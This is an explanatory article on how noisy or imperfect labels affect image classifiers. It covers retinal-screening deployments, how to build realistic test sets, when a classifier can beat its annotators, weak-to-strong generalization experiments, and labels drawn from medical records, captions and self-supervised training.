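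To avoid mistakes, the system rejected photographs that were not clear enough. In the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received. Only two of the clinics had a room that staff could darken, and in a bright room the pupil stays small and the photograph comes out dark. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. For some, this meant a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

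A test on clear photographs would have missed all of this. A system that refuses 21% of images and is right on 95% of the rest gives a correct answer for only 75% of patients. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens to the other patients, and the people who run the clinic can't judge it without knowing the refusal rate.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of a Google system in routine use. The study randomly sampled about 1% of the patients whom the system had screened at 45 sites in southern India. Ophthalmologists graded photographs of 4,537 patients and settled disagreements by discussion. Among the 3,941 patients with gradable photographs, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients.

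These figures are close to what a good laboratory test would give, but only about 3.7% of the 3,941 patients had severe disease. As a result, about half the patients flagged as severe did not have severe disease (roughly 142 correct alarms and 137 false ones). In a test set with equal numbers of severe and other cases, about 96% of the patients flagged by the same system would have had severe disease. Specialists can sort out the false alarms if there are enough specialists to see twice as many patients. The accuracy figures also leave out the 13% of patients whose photographs nobody could grade.

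### How to build a realistic test

A team that plans to use a classifier in a particular place can build its own test from images taken there. The steps below assume that the team has settled the class definitions and can pay for several hundred labels.

1. Sample from the place of use. Draw images at random from everything the classifier would receive, over enough days, devices and staff to cover the usual variation. If the classifier will later move to new sites, keep some whole sites out of training and tuning and test on those.

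2. Keep the unclear images. Count how many the classifier refuses and how many the annotators cannot judge, and report both numbers beside the accuracy. Removing these images makes the remaining ones easier than the classifier's real work.

3. Collect several independent answers per image from people who cannot see the classifier's output, and store every answer. Use an expert panel or a medical test for the final answer where one is available. Report accuracy separately for images on which the annotators agreed and for those on which they did not.

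4. Never reuse the votes that selected an image to describe how clear it is. As Engstrom and colleagues found, such votes make the selected images look clearer than they are. Fresh votes from other annotators avoid this.

5. Report results by subgroup, such as site, device, lighting and patient group, and for each class. For ImageNet, Shankar and colleagues recommend separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects. Choose the subgroups before seeing the results, since among many small groups one will look bad by chance.

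6. Compare the share of each class in the sample with its share in service. If the team added extra images of a rare class, it must weight them down when it calculates overall accuracy and the share of false alarms.

7. Give the margin of error. For a measured accuracy p on n independent images, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At an accuracy of 90%, this gives:

| Images | Margin either way |
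|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points |
| 400 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points |

The margin of error for a group depends on how many test images come from that group. If 1,000 images include 50 taken at night, the margin for night images is about 8 percentage points. If 3.7% of 1,000 patients have a severe disease, the classifier's detection rate for severe cases is measured on 37 people and has a margin of about 10 points. A team that cares about rare cases should therefore look for more of them and weight the results to correct for the extra cases.

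The formula also assumes that each image provides separate evidence, which is not so when many come from one camera or one patient. If each camera supplies m images and the correlation between results from the same camera is r, then n images are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 cameras, 50 images from each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 images are worth about 170, and the margin grows from 1.9 points to 4.5. Adding cameras then improves the estimate far more than adding images from the same ones.

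## Whether a classifier can be more accurate than its annotators

Guan and colleagues, who trained a network with a separate output for each doctor, show that a classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. They describe the opposite conclusion as intuitive. The reasoning behind it is that training pushes a network to reproduce its labels, some of which are wrong. A network that reproduced them perfectly would make all the annotators' mistakes, and a less perfect one would add its own, so the network could never be more accurate than its labels.

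A classifier can be more accurate than its annotators because it can reproduce a mistake on a new image only if something in the image predicts it. Suppose annotators mislabel a random 20% of cat photographs as "dog" because they misclick. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the mislabelled cats from the others, so the classifier learns to match the share of each label and gives every cat a probability of about 80% for "cat". It outputs the most probable class, so it labels every cat correctly, while the annotators labelled 80% correctly.

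### Digits with random labels

Guan and colleagues demonstrated this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, whose true labels are known. They changed each training label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other nine digits, then trained a small network on 50,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others. They corrupted the labels once, before training. If they had drawn new labels on each pass through the images, the mistakes would have averaged out and the task would have been easier.

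| Wrong training labels | Share of the right label | Share of each wrong label | Network's test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 8.23% |

In the last row, 20% of the labels are correct, but the network classifies more than 90% of the images correctly. It can do this because the wrong labels are divided among the other nine digits. Even when 80% of the labels on images of a four are wrong, "four" is still more than twice as common as any other label on them, as the two middle columns show.

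With K classes, a share e of wrong labels and an even spread of the errors, the right label is the most common one as long as 1 − e is greater than e/(K − 1), which means

e < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for ImageNet's thousand. Guan and colleagues found that the network's error rises catastrophically only when the labels are extremely unreliable.

Unreliable labels still have a cost, because each one contains less information. Guan and colleagues report that the mutual information between label and truth gives at least a rough exchange rate between noisy and correct labels. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a label reduces the uncertainty about the true class. With equally common classes and evenly spread errors, it is

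log₂ K + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂(e/(K − 1)).

For ten classes, a correct label supplies 3.32 bits of information. A label that is wrong half the time supplies 0.74 bits, so about 4.5 such labels are worth one correct label. At an error rate of 80%, it takes about 52 labels to match one correct label, so the 50,000 training labels are worth fewer than 1,000 correct ones. At an error rate of 90%, the formula gives exactly zero bits per label.

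A similar calculation shows how much data the averaging needs. The right label is the most common in the long run, but in a small group of images a wrong one can be more common by chance. A group of similar images must contain about 17 images for the right label to lead any particular wrong one by three standard deviations if half the labels are wrong, about 200 if 80% are wrong, and about 4,000 if 88% are wrong. MNIST has roughly 5,000 training images of each digit, but people write the same digit in different ways, so groups of similar images are smaller than that. A network does not literally count labels, but these numbers suggest why it can still learn the right ones when 80% are wrong and would have difficulty just below 90%.

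On test labels corrupted in the same way, with 80% wrong, the network would score only about 19%, and a perfect one 20%.

### Errors that follow the picture

A network can average out errors in the labels only if images of a class share features that it can detect. Images of the digit four share an arrangement of strokes, so each labelled four helps the network recognise the others. Pictures of random dots have no such features in common, so a network could fit their labels only by memorising each one. A large network can also memorise wrong labels on ordinary images if it is trained for too long, which removes some of the benefit of averaging.

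The even spread of errors is the least realistic part of the experiment. If every wrong label on a four were "nine", the right label would stop being the most common at an error rate of 50% instead of 90%. Because a network responds to features, the error rate that matters is the one for each recognisable kind of image, and the average over the whole collection can be misleading.

Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs of snakes, including 100 sidewinders. Annotators labelled 60 of the sidewinders "horned viper" and made no other mistakes, so 99.4% of the labels are right. A network that learns the share of each label for every species and predicts the most common one calls all 100 sidewinders horned vipers. It is right 99.0% of the time, less often than its annotators.

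Neither more photographs of sidewinders nor more votes would help. With more photographs, the network's probability for "horned viper" settles at 60%, so it gives that wrong answer more consistently.

### Crowd workers and networks on the same images

Human errors fall somewhere between the random-digit and sidewinder cases. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the three sets of crowd labels were right 82% to 83% of the time. All thirteen networks trained on crowd labels were more accurate than all three sets, with accuracies from 84.5% to 90.0%.

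The comparison gave neither people nor networks an obvious advantage. Both classified the same images, none of which the networks had trained on, and both were scored against CIFAR-10's official labels, which did not come from these crowd workers.

But the human accuracy figure is for single answers from crowd workers. The majority vote of three workers on each CIFAR-10 image is right about 91% of the time, slightly more often than the best network. The networks were more accurate than their own training labels only if those labels were single answers. They probably were, since Liu and colleagues describe the data as three noisy annotations per image and, in a later test, trained each network on one of the three sets. A network trained on majority votes would have needed more than 91% accuracy to surpass its labels.

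Ordinary training on noisy labels removed only about a seventh of the annotators' errors, while co-teaching removed more than two-fifths. A large part of the error left after ordinary training therefore probably came from memorising the annotators' mistakes, not from a limit set by the labels.

Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' mistakes resembled one another more than they resembled people's, even when the networks were trained on different sets of labels. If each network had mainly copied its annotators, its mistakes would have resembled theirs. The networks were more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on images for which the networks had low confidence.

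A network can also be less accurate than its training labels for reasons unrelated to the labels. The network in *Step-E* was less accurate than the majority labels it was trained on, and training it on the official labels instead raised its accuracy by only two points.

### How often EVA-02 repeats a wrong label

EVA-02, the best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested on ImageNet, only matched the accuracy of the original labels. The original label is valid for 43,964 (91.37%) of the 48,114 validation images that show at least one of the classes. EVA-02, which was trained on labels collected in the same way, gives a valid answer for 91.38%.

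However, EVA-02 and the original labels differ in which images they get right. EVA-02 gives a valid answer for about 1,396 of the 4,150 images whose original label is wrong and an invalid answer for about 1,394 of the images whose original label is valid, so the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly.

Volkov and colleagues do not report how often EVA-02 repeats a wrong label, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum:

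1. EVA-02 matches the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114 images, or about 43,943.
2. Where the original label is valid, EVA-02 gives a valid answer on 96.91% of the 28,685 images with one class and on 96.68% of the 15,279 images with several. That makes about 42,570 images. It cannot have matched the original label on more of these images than that, because every match is also a valid answer.
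3. The other matches, about 1,370, must fall on the 4,150 images whose original label is wrong. This is at least 33% of them.

A model that guessed at random among the 1,000 classes would repeat about four of these labels. The share that EVA-02 repeated is probably above the minimum, because on images with several classes it must sometimes have named a valid class other than the original label. The share is at most 66.4%, because EVA-02 answered the other 33.6% correctly.

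These were validation images, so EVA-02 cannot simply have memorised their labels during training. It must have learned something that leads to the same wrong answer on new images, perhaps because annotators made the same systematic mistakes on the training images.

The same calculation for other models suggests that this is not the only explanation. EfficientNetV2, which was also trained on ImageNet's labels, must have repeated at least 20% of the wrong labels. The largest version of SigLIP 2, which learned to match web images with text, must have repeated at least 14%. SigLIP 2 may have picked up some of the same confusions from the web, where ImageNet's organisers also found their images. Some pictures may look so much like another class that people and models make the same mistake independently. The calculation gives no useful minimum for GPT-5.4. These figures are minimums, so the differences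 between them do not show how much more one model repeats than another.

Some of the repeated labels may also be correct as ImageNet uses the class names. The new class definitions may not fit the training images, where about a quarter of the "tiger cats" seem to be tigers. A classifier that calls a tiger a "tiger cat" has learned the class as its annotators used it, though this repeats their mistake if the definition excludes tigers. The new annotators were also not experts on wildlife, so a few of the labels they rejected may be correct.

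### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Researchers can study a fallible teacher more easily if the teacher is another model, because they can choose how good it is and obtain as many labels as they want. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used small models in place of people to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They use the term "weak-to-strong generalization" for cases where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

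Most of their experiments used language models, but one used ImageNet. The weak teacher was AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 competition, which labelled the validation images with 56.6% accuracy. The strong students were two networks that had learned from images without labels, by a method called DINO. Burns and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained one new layer to turn their outputs into ImageNet classes. They trained it on 40,000 of AlexNet's labels and tested it on the other 10,000 images. For comparison, they trained another such layer on ImageNet's own labels.

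| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on ImageNet's labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The last column is the student's gain over AlexNet divided by the gain it could have made with ImageNet's labels. For ViT-B/8 this is 7.6 points out of 18.3. The stronger student gained more points but fell further short of the gain it could have made.

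The explanation is similar to the one for the digits. The training part has an average of 40 images per class, and AlexNet labels about 23 of them correctly. The student already groups similar pictures together, so the labels mainly serve to name the groups. Where AlexNet's mistakes don't follow these groups, they act like random noise and tend to average out.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) suggests that a student improves by departing from its teacher's labels. It repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a slightly different final layer, and the students' accuracy rose as their predictions moved further from the labels of their teacher, AlexNet. On ImageNet, ViT-B/8 also did better than in the original experiment.

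Disagreement alone cannot be enough, because a student that guessed would disagree with its teacher most of the time. The theory behind this result has the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε,

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. The student is certain to do better only if the remainder ε is smaller than the misfit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, show that ε disappears when the student's predictions equal the average prediction of the teachers that could have produced it.

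A simplified example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the right output for an image is 1, and three weak teachers, trained on different samples, give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. A student that outputs the teachers' mean, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. This is 0.027 lower than the teachers' average error, and the difference equals the average squared distance between the student's output and the teachers' outputs. Averaging removes the part of the error that varies between teachers but not the part they share.

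This also means that a student can improve less on a good teacher. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that a student's error cannot fall faster with more data than its teacher's if the teacher is optimally tuned. If the teacher is poorly tuned, the student's error sometimes can fall faster, even when the teacher's does not fall with more data. Their models are much simpler than image classifiers and predict numbers instead of classes, so the result is at most a guide to how neural networks behave.

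### Easy and hard cues

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes one way a student could recognise something that its teacher cannot, which removing the teacher's random errors does not explain. The paper divides the evidence in an image into cues that are easy or hard to learn. A dog's face might be an easy cue and its tail a hard one, because the tail takes up little of the picture. In the paper's model, some images contain only easy cues, some only hard ones, and some both.

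The weak teacher learns only easy cues, such as a dog's face. It correctly labels images that contain an easy cue and guesses on the rest, getting half of them wrong. But many of the correctly labelled images also contain a hard cue, such as the dog's tail, and the student can learn from these that the tail belongs to a dog. It can then recognise dogs whose faces are hidden, even though the teacher could only guess at them. Similarly, people who can name an animal only when they see it clearly could, in principle, teach a network to recognise it in poor light.

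Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the amount of data. With too little, the student memorises irrelevant details and does little better than the teacher. With more, it learns the hard cues. With abundant data, at some point early in training the student predicts the true label even for training images the teacher mislabelled.

If training continues past that point, the advantage can disappear. In simulations with 20,000 images, the student's test accuracy approached 100% and then fell as the student began to fit the wrong labels. Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. They give the usual explanation for memorised labels, which is that the wrong ones dominate the gradient once the network is confident about the others.

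They also tried a version with real images. They darkened the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard cues, surrounded every digit with random noise, and joined the digits in pairs that were either both odd or both even. The task was to classify each pair as odd or even.

| Images labelled by the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
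| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The student's advantage appears, peaks at 1,000 images and then shrinks, as the theory predicts. But the students' results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, and each was run only five times, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline in much larger language models. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On their language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have closed about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest recovered only about a third of that. Choosing the right time to stop therefore requires some labels that are better than the training labels.

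### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A teacher's errors are more harmful when they follow a cue that the student can detect. Burns and colleagues tested this by making several sets of wrong labels with the same error rate but different patterns. In one set they changed labels at random, and in another they changed the labels of the longest texts. Students trained on the random errors often kept improving throughout training, but students trained on the length-based errors quickly learned to copy them.

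In a simpler experiment, the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could reproduce all of the teacher's answers. The student was hardly more accurate than the teacher. When Burns and colleagues replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random mistakes, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

In the most extreme test, each question included the weak teacher's answer. The students closed 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without it.

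Photographs can also contain such cues, which are called spurious because they accompany a label without being part of what the class means. If annotators label any desk with a monitor "desktop computer", a network will learn to do the same, which may explain why ViT-3B gave that answer for a desk with no visible computer. The sidewinder's horns are also a spurious cue if annotators label any snake with horns a horned viper.

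One remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the strongest student. The reward slightly hurt results when the student was not much stronger than its teacher. The share was still only about 5% when the answer was written into the question. Burns and colleagues also tried Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, which is less sensitive to wrong labels, but it did no better than cross-entropy. Methods that help with random mistakes may therefore do little for the mistakes of a weak model.

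### A weak model in place of a person

The experiment with AlexNet shows that a student can surpass AlexNet, but not that it can surpass people, because AlexNet learned from human labels and Burns and colleagues scored both models against human labels. If the student classified an image correctly that the annotators had mislabeled, its answer would have been counted as an error.

AlexNet is also a poor imitation of a human annotator. It was wrong on 43% of the images, largely because it is bad at recognising objects. A crowd worker who labels a sidewinder "horned viper" can see the snake clearly but does not know its name. The worker is likely to repeat that mistake on every clear picture of the species, whereas a weak network's mistakes may depend more on the angle, lighting or background. Liu and colleagues also found that networks err differently from people, which is a further reason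 for caution.

Using weak networks as teachers instead of people could make the results look too good. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suspect that this would not hold for human teachers, because future models trained on large amounts of human data will be good at predicting what people say. Such a model might learn to give an annotator's answer even when it could have given a better one. They suggest checking this by having schoolchildren label data for a strong model, so that the labels come from people with limited knowledge instead of a weak network.

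Another weakness of the language experiments is that the strong models had probably been trained on human answers to similar questions before the weak teacher labelled anything, so the weak labels may only have brought out what the models had already learned. The image experiment avoids this problem because the DINO networks were pretrained without any image labels. Their improvement over AlexNet is better evidence that a network can learn to organise images usefully before it is trained on class labels.

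### Three different limits

Within a fixed list of classes, a classifier can be more accurate than its average annotator on the kinds of image it can recognise and for which the most common label is right, provided that it has enough examples and does not memorise the exceptions. It can improve further if annotators use easy cues to label images correctly and the classifier learns harder cues from those same images. Where most annotators make the same mistake, the classifier will usually make it too. A classifier that surpasses its annotators on blurred photographs of cats can therefore do worse than they do on sidewinders, if most of them mislabel that snake.

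A distinction that annotators cannot see is a more serious obstacle. If they call each species "horned viper" half the time and "sidewinder" the other half, the labels contain no information about which snake is which, so averaging them will not help.

Labels often contain a little information that is lost when a classifier simply picks the most probable class. Suppose annotators call 60% of sidewinders and 95% of horned vipers "horned viper". A network trained on these labels that can distinguish the two species will give "horned viper" a probability of about 0.60 for sidewinders and 0.95 for horned vipers. It will classify both as horned vipers, because that is the more probable class in both cases. Someone who knew about the confusion could set the threshold for "horned viper" at 0.8 and separate the two species almost perfectly, even though most of the sidewinder labels were wrong.

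Even when the labels contain no such information, the classifier can be corrected with little extra labeling if the network's features already separate the two groups. Burns and colleagues tested how well a single added layer, trained on correct labels, could read the right answers from a language model's internal features. Its accuracy was 72% with the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak teacher's labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract, even though many of those labels were wrong. For the snakes, an expert might then need to label only a few photographs. If no person can see the difference, the correct labels have to come from another source, such as a laboratory test.

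No amount of training can help a classifier correctly label an image that shows none of its available classes. ImageNet's validation set has 1,886 such images. Volkov and colleagues left them out, but if they had counted these images as errors, EVA-02's score would have been 87.9% instead of 91.4%.

For example, some images labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets. A network may well have features that separate the two animals perfectly, but it cannot output "domestic ferret" until someone adds that to the list of classes.

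## Labels from measurements, captions and other models

Image labels can come from sources other than a person looking at the image. A hospital can take them from a blood test, a biopsy or the patient's own account. A company training on web images can use their captions, and a dataset builder can use another model's predictions. Some of these sources contain information that no annotator could get from the image, but all of them contain errors.

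### Sex and age from photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict facts about patients that retinal photographs were not previously thought to show. The labels came from the patients' records and health checks instead of from doctors' readings of the photographs.

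The training images came from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 of them were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the others had attended clinics that use EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. These are the results for 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers:

| Prediction | Network | Guessing, or always giving the average |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
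| Current smoker (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error) | 3.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error) | 11.4 mmHg | 14.6 mmHg |
| Body mass index (average error) | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The AUC for sex is the probability that the network gives a higher score for "male" to a randomly chosen man than to a randomly chosen woman. On 999 EyePACS patients, most of whom were Hispanic, the AUC was again 0.97 and the average age error was 3.4 years. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Screening and Diagnosis of Systemic Diseases*, a review of such studies, lists AUCs from 0.85 to 0.97 for sex and age errors from 2.4 to 6.3 years.

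Each patient's recorded sex let the network find a difference between men's and women's photographs, even though no one knew where to look for one. It also provided reliable labels for the test. If doctors had labelled the photographs by guessing each patient's sex, about half the labels would have been wrong, and a network could have learned nothing from them.

To find out which parts of the eye mattered, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that mark the regions they rely on. They showed ophthalmologists 100 images without saying which prediction each belonged to. The marks for age mostly fell on the blood vessels, and those for sex on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Another review, *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, lists a 2021 study that also identified the fovea, the centre of sharp vision.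 Such maps show which regions a network uses but not what it detects there.

The networks did less well on some facts that matter more to a doctor. Predicted blood pressure rose with true blood pressure up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off. For HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar levels, the average error was 1.39 percentage points, compared with 1.67 for always predicting the average HbA1c.

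Another network predicted which UK Biobank volunteers would have a heart attack or another major cardiac event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of SCORE, a European risk calculator. The test set had only 150 events, so the network's AUC could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 0.74. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, and a network that can estimate age to within about three years may be relying largely on age. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, examined the same problem in 3,000 participants of a health study in Qatar.

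Some of these labels are harder to collect than others. Google's *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (2018) points out that most risk factors can be learned by asking the patient, but cholesterol requires a blood sample. In an American heart registry that Poplin and colleagues cite, fewer than 30% of patients had all the data for a ten-year risk score, mostly because cholesterol values were missing. Labels for outcomes also require following many people for years. About 1% of the UK Biobank volunteers had a cardiac event within five years, so collecting 1,000 events at that rate would mean following some 95,000 people.

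### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Labels from outside the image can also help when doctors do read the image. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that a system trained on clinicians' assessments treats their current performance as a ceiling. This claim is too strong for random mistakes, which a classifier can average out, but it is fair for signs that clinicians don't look for, because their labels don't record them.

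The article's example is a study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that dates from the 1950s, but many patients with a low grade are in pain, and many with a high grade have little pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

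To find out, the researchers trained a network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in a questionnaire. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes the design. The training group had 2,877 people and the validation group 1,295, all aged 45 to 79 and with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. During training, the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, so it still relied partly on human readings.

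The researchers then compared the pain of Black and other patients with equal severity scores. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the average gap in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43%. If the gap were 10 points before adjustment, 9.1 points would remain between patients with the same grade and 5.7 between patients with the same network score. The ratio of the two percentages is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 11.8, but the network's score accounted for more of the gap throughout that range. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

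*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by describing the racial disparity as eliminated, when more than half the gap in pain remained. The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label, since networks trained without the minority patients did worse than networks trained on the same number of patients from a diverse group.

Reported pain is also a rough label because it depends on mood, medication and how a person uses the questionnaire's scale. An X-ray shows little of this, so much of it acts as random error. A more serious problem would arise if a network detected a patient's group from the image, as the retinal networks detected sex, and predicted more pain for everyone in that group. This would shrink the gap without revealing anything about the knee. Testing whether the score also separates patients with more and less pain within each group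 is a useful check.

### Biopsies and follow-up

A test's reference standard is the source of the answers it treats as true. For cancer, a biopsy is usually a better reference standard than an opinion about a scan, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself, though this still involves human judgement. Because biopsies are invasive, doctors perform them only on patients they already suspect have cancer, and that selection distorts the labels.

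Suppose radiologists read 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show a cancer. They send 400 women for biopsies, which find 48 of the cancers, and they miss the other 12. A classifier flags 45 of the 48 cancers and 8 of the 12. Over the next two years, 9 of the missed cancers are diagnosed, including 6 that the classifier had flagged.

| Cancers counted | Found by radiologists | Found by classifier |
|---|---|---|
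| Those confirmed by the first biopsies | 48 of 48 (100%) | 45 of 48 (94%) |
| Also those that appear within two years | 48 of 57 (84%) | 51 of 57 (89%) |
| All, including those nobody has found | 48 of 60 (80%) | 53 of 60 (88%) |

If the labels come only from biopsies, the classifier cannot be shown to find more cancers than the radiologists, because only women they flagged have a biopsy. If the team treats everyone else as healthy, the eight extra cancers the classifier found count as false alarms. Training on the same labels would also teach a network that the 12 missed cancers are healthy tissue. These errors are systematic if radiologists tend to miss the same kind of tumour.

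Follow-up restores the right order in this example, but it takes time, and someone has to choose how long to wait. After a short wait, patients with slow-growing tumours may still be labelled healthy, while after a long one, some of the cancers will have started after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them. Patients who move away or change hospitals may also disappear from the records.

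### Treatment and other faults in records

An outcome reflects what doctors did as well as what the image showed. Suppose 100 patients have badly narrowed arteries, and half of such patients have a heart attack within five years if nobody treats them. Doctors treat 80 of the 100, which halves their risk. The group then has

20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.25 = 30

heart attacks instead of 50. A network trained on these outcomes learns that narrowed arteries carry a 30% risk. As a forecast under present care this is correct, but as advice on whom to treat it is misleading, because part of the reason for the low figure is that doctors already treat most of these patients.

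Records can also measure something other than what the label's name suggests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a case from outside imaging, in which a program used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the program underestimated their needs. Even perfectly accurate cost figures would not have prevented this. Obermeyer and colleagues, who found the problem, studied one program at one medical centre and later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

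Smaller faults are common and less harmful. UK Biobank gave Poplin and colleagues only the year of birth, so a recorded age could be wrong by several months. This error is unrelated to the retina, so it adds only a little noise. A dataset builder should therefore ask whether the errors in each record depend on who the patient is, who treated them or what a doctor saw in the image. Errors that depend on none of these are usually harmless, even when there are many.

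### Captions as labels

Most people who post a photograph online write something beside it, and they often know more than the picture shows. For example, the wildlife biologist in Utah whose photograph was labeled "horned viper" in ImageNet knew where he had taken it. A model trained on captions can use such knowledge without an annotator.

CLIP trains one network to turn images into lists of numbers and another to do the same for captions. Training compares every image in a batch with every caption, and makes each image's list more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions. Suppose a batch has three pairs, and the scaled similarities of a snake photograph to the three captions are 2, 1 and 0, with its own caption first. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the first, about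 0.41. This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier, with the captions in the batch in place of a fixed list of classes. Training also applies the loss in the other direction, matching each caption to the images.

SigLIP and its 2025 successor, SigLIP 2, replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no prediction for each image-caption pair. Models trained either way can classify images without further training. The user writes the class names, often in phrases such as "a photo of a mink", and the model picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

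The expert's relabelling of the weasel family allows a small test of what captions add. Kisel and colleagues renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" and scored models on the 159 images that then had a label from the four classes.

| | Right on all 159 images | Right on the 47 with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's original labels | 70.4% | 0% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 80.5% | 57.4% |
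| GPT-4o, a multimodal language model | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version, trained on captions | 91.8% | 89.4% |

All three models were more accurate than the original labels here, including EVA-02, which had trained on labels of the same kind. SigLIP 2 did best, probably because people who post a picture of a mink or a pet ferret usually know which it is. The sample is small, and SigLIP 2 led EVA-02 by 18 images.

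Captions have their own errors. Many describe the occasion instead of the object, and a tourist captioning a photo may misname a snake as easily as a crowd worker would. If most web captions confuse two species, a model trained on those captions will learn the same mistake. Captions also seldom mention everything in view, so they are a poor guide to what is in the background.

People still write the captions and decide which image-and-text pairs to keep, either directly or by choosing a filtering program. They also write the class names, and a poor name, such as "black-footed ferret" for pictures of pet ferrets, can ruin accuracy on that class. Annotators usually label the test set.

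### Images without labels

Self-supervised training uses neither labels nor captions. DINO, the method that supplied the strong students in the image experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, makes several crops of one photograph, changes their colours, and trains a network to give matching outputs for the different versions. The target outputs come from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. Further adjustments keep the network from giving the same output for every image, which would make the outputs match without teaching the network anything.

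After training on enough images, the network's outputs for pictures of the same kind of thing tend to lie close together, but these groups have no names. Kisel and colleagues tested two ways of adding names to DINOv3, a model from 2025. In the first, they used the largest version to find the 11 labelled ImageNet training images most similar to each test image, and chose the class from those images' labels. In the second, they gave a smaller version the class names as text, through an added network that links DINOv3's outputs to language.

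| Model and source of class names | All images, original labels | Images with one class and a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, largest version, ImageNet's labelled images | 84.2% | 27.1% |
| DINOv3, smaller version, class names as text | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| EfficientNetV2, trained on ImageNet's labels | 85.3% | 28.6% |

The last column gives accuracy on the new labels for 1,894 images. The version that used ImageNet's labels to name images was about as accurate here as a network trained on those labels from the start, although its own network was trained without labels. The version with text was more accurate despite being smaller. The two versions differ in more than the source of the names, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that source, but the likely explanation is that errors in ImageNet's labels carried over to the first version. If annotators labelled sidewinders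 "horned viper" in the training set, the 11 nearest neighbours of a new sidewinder will mostly have that label, however well the network separates the two snakes.

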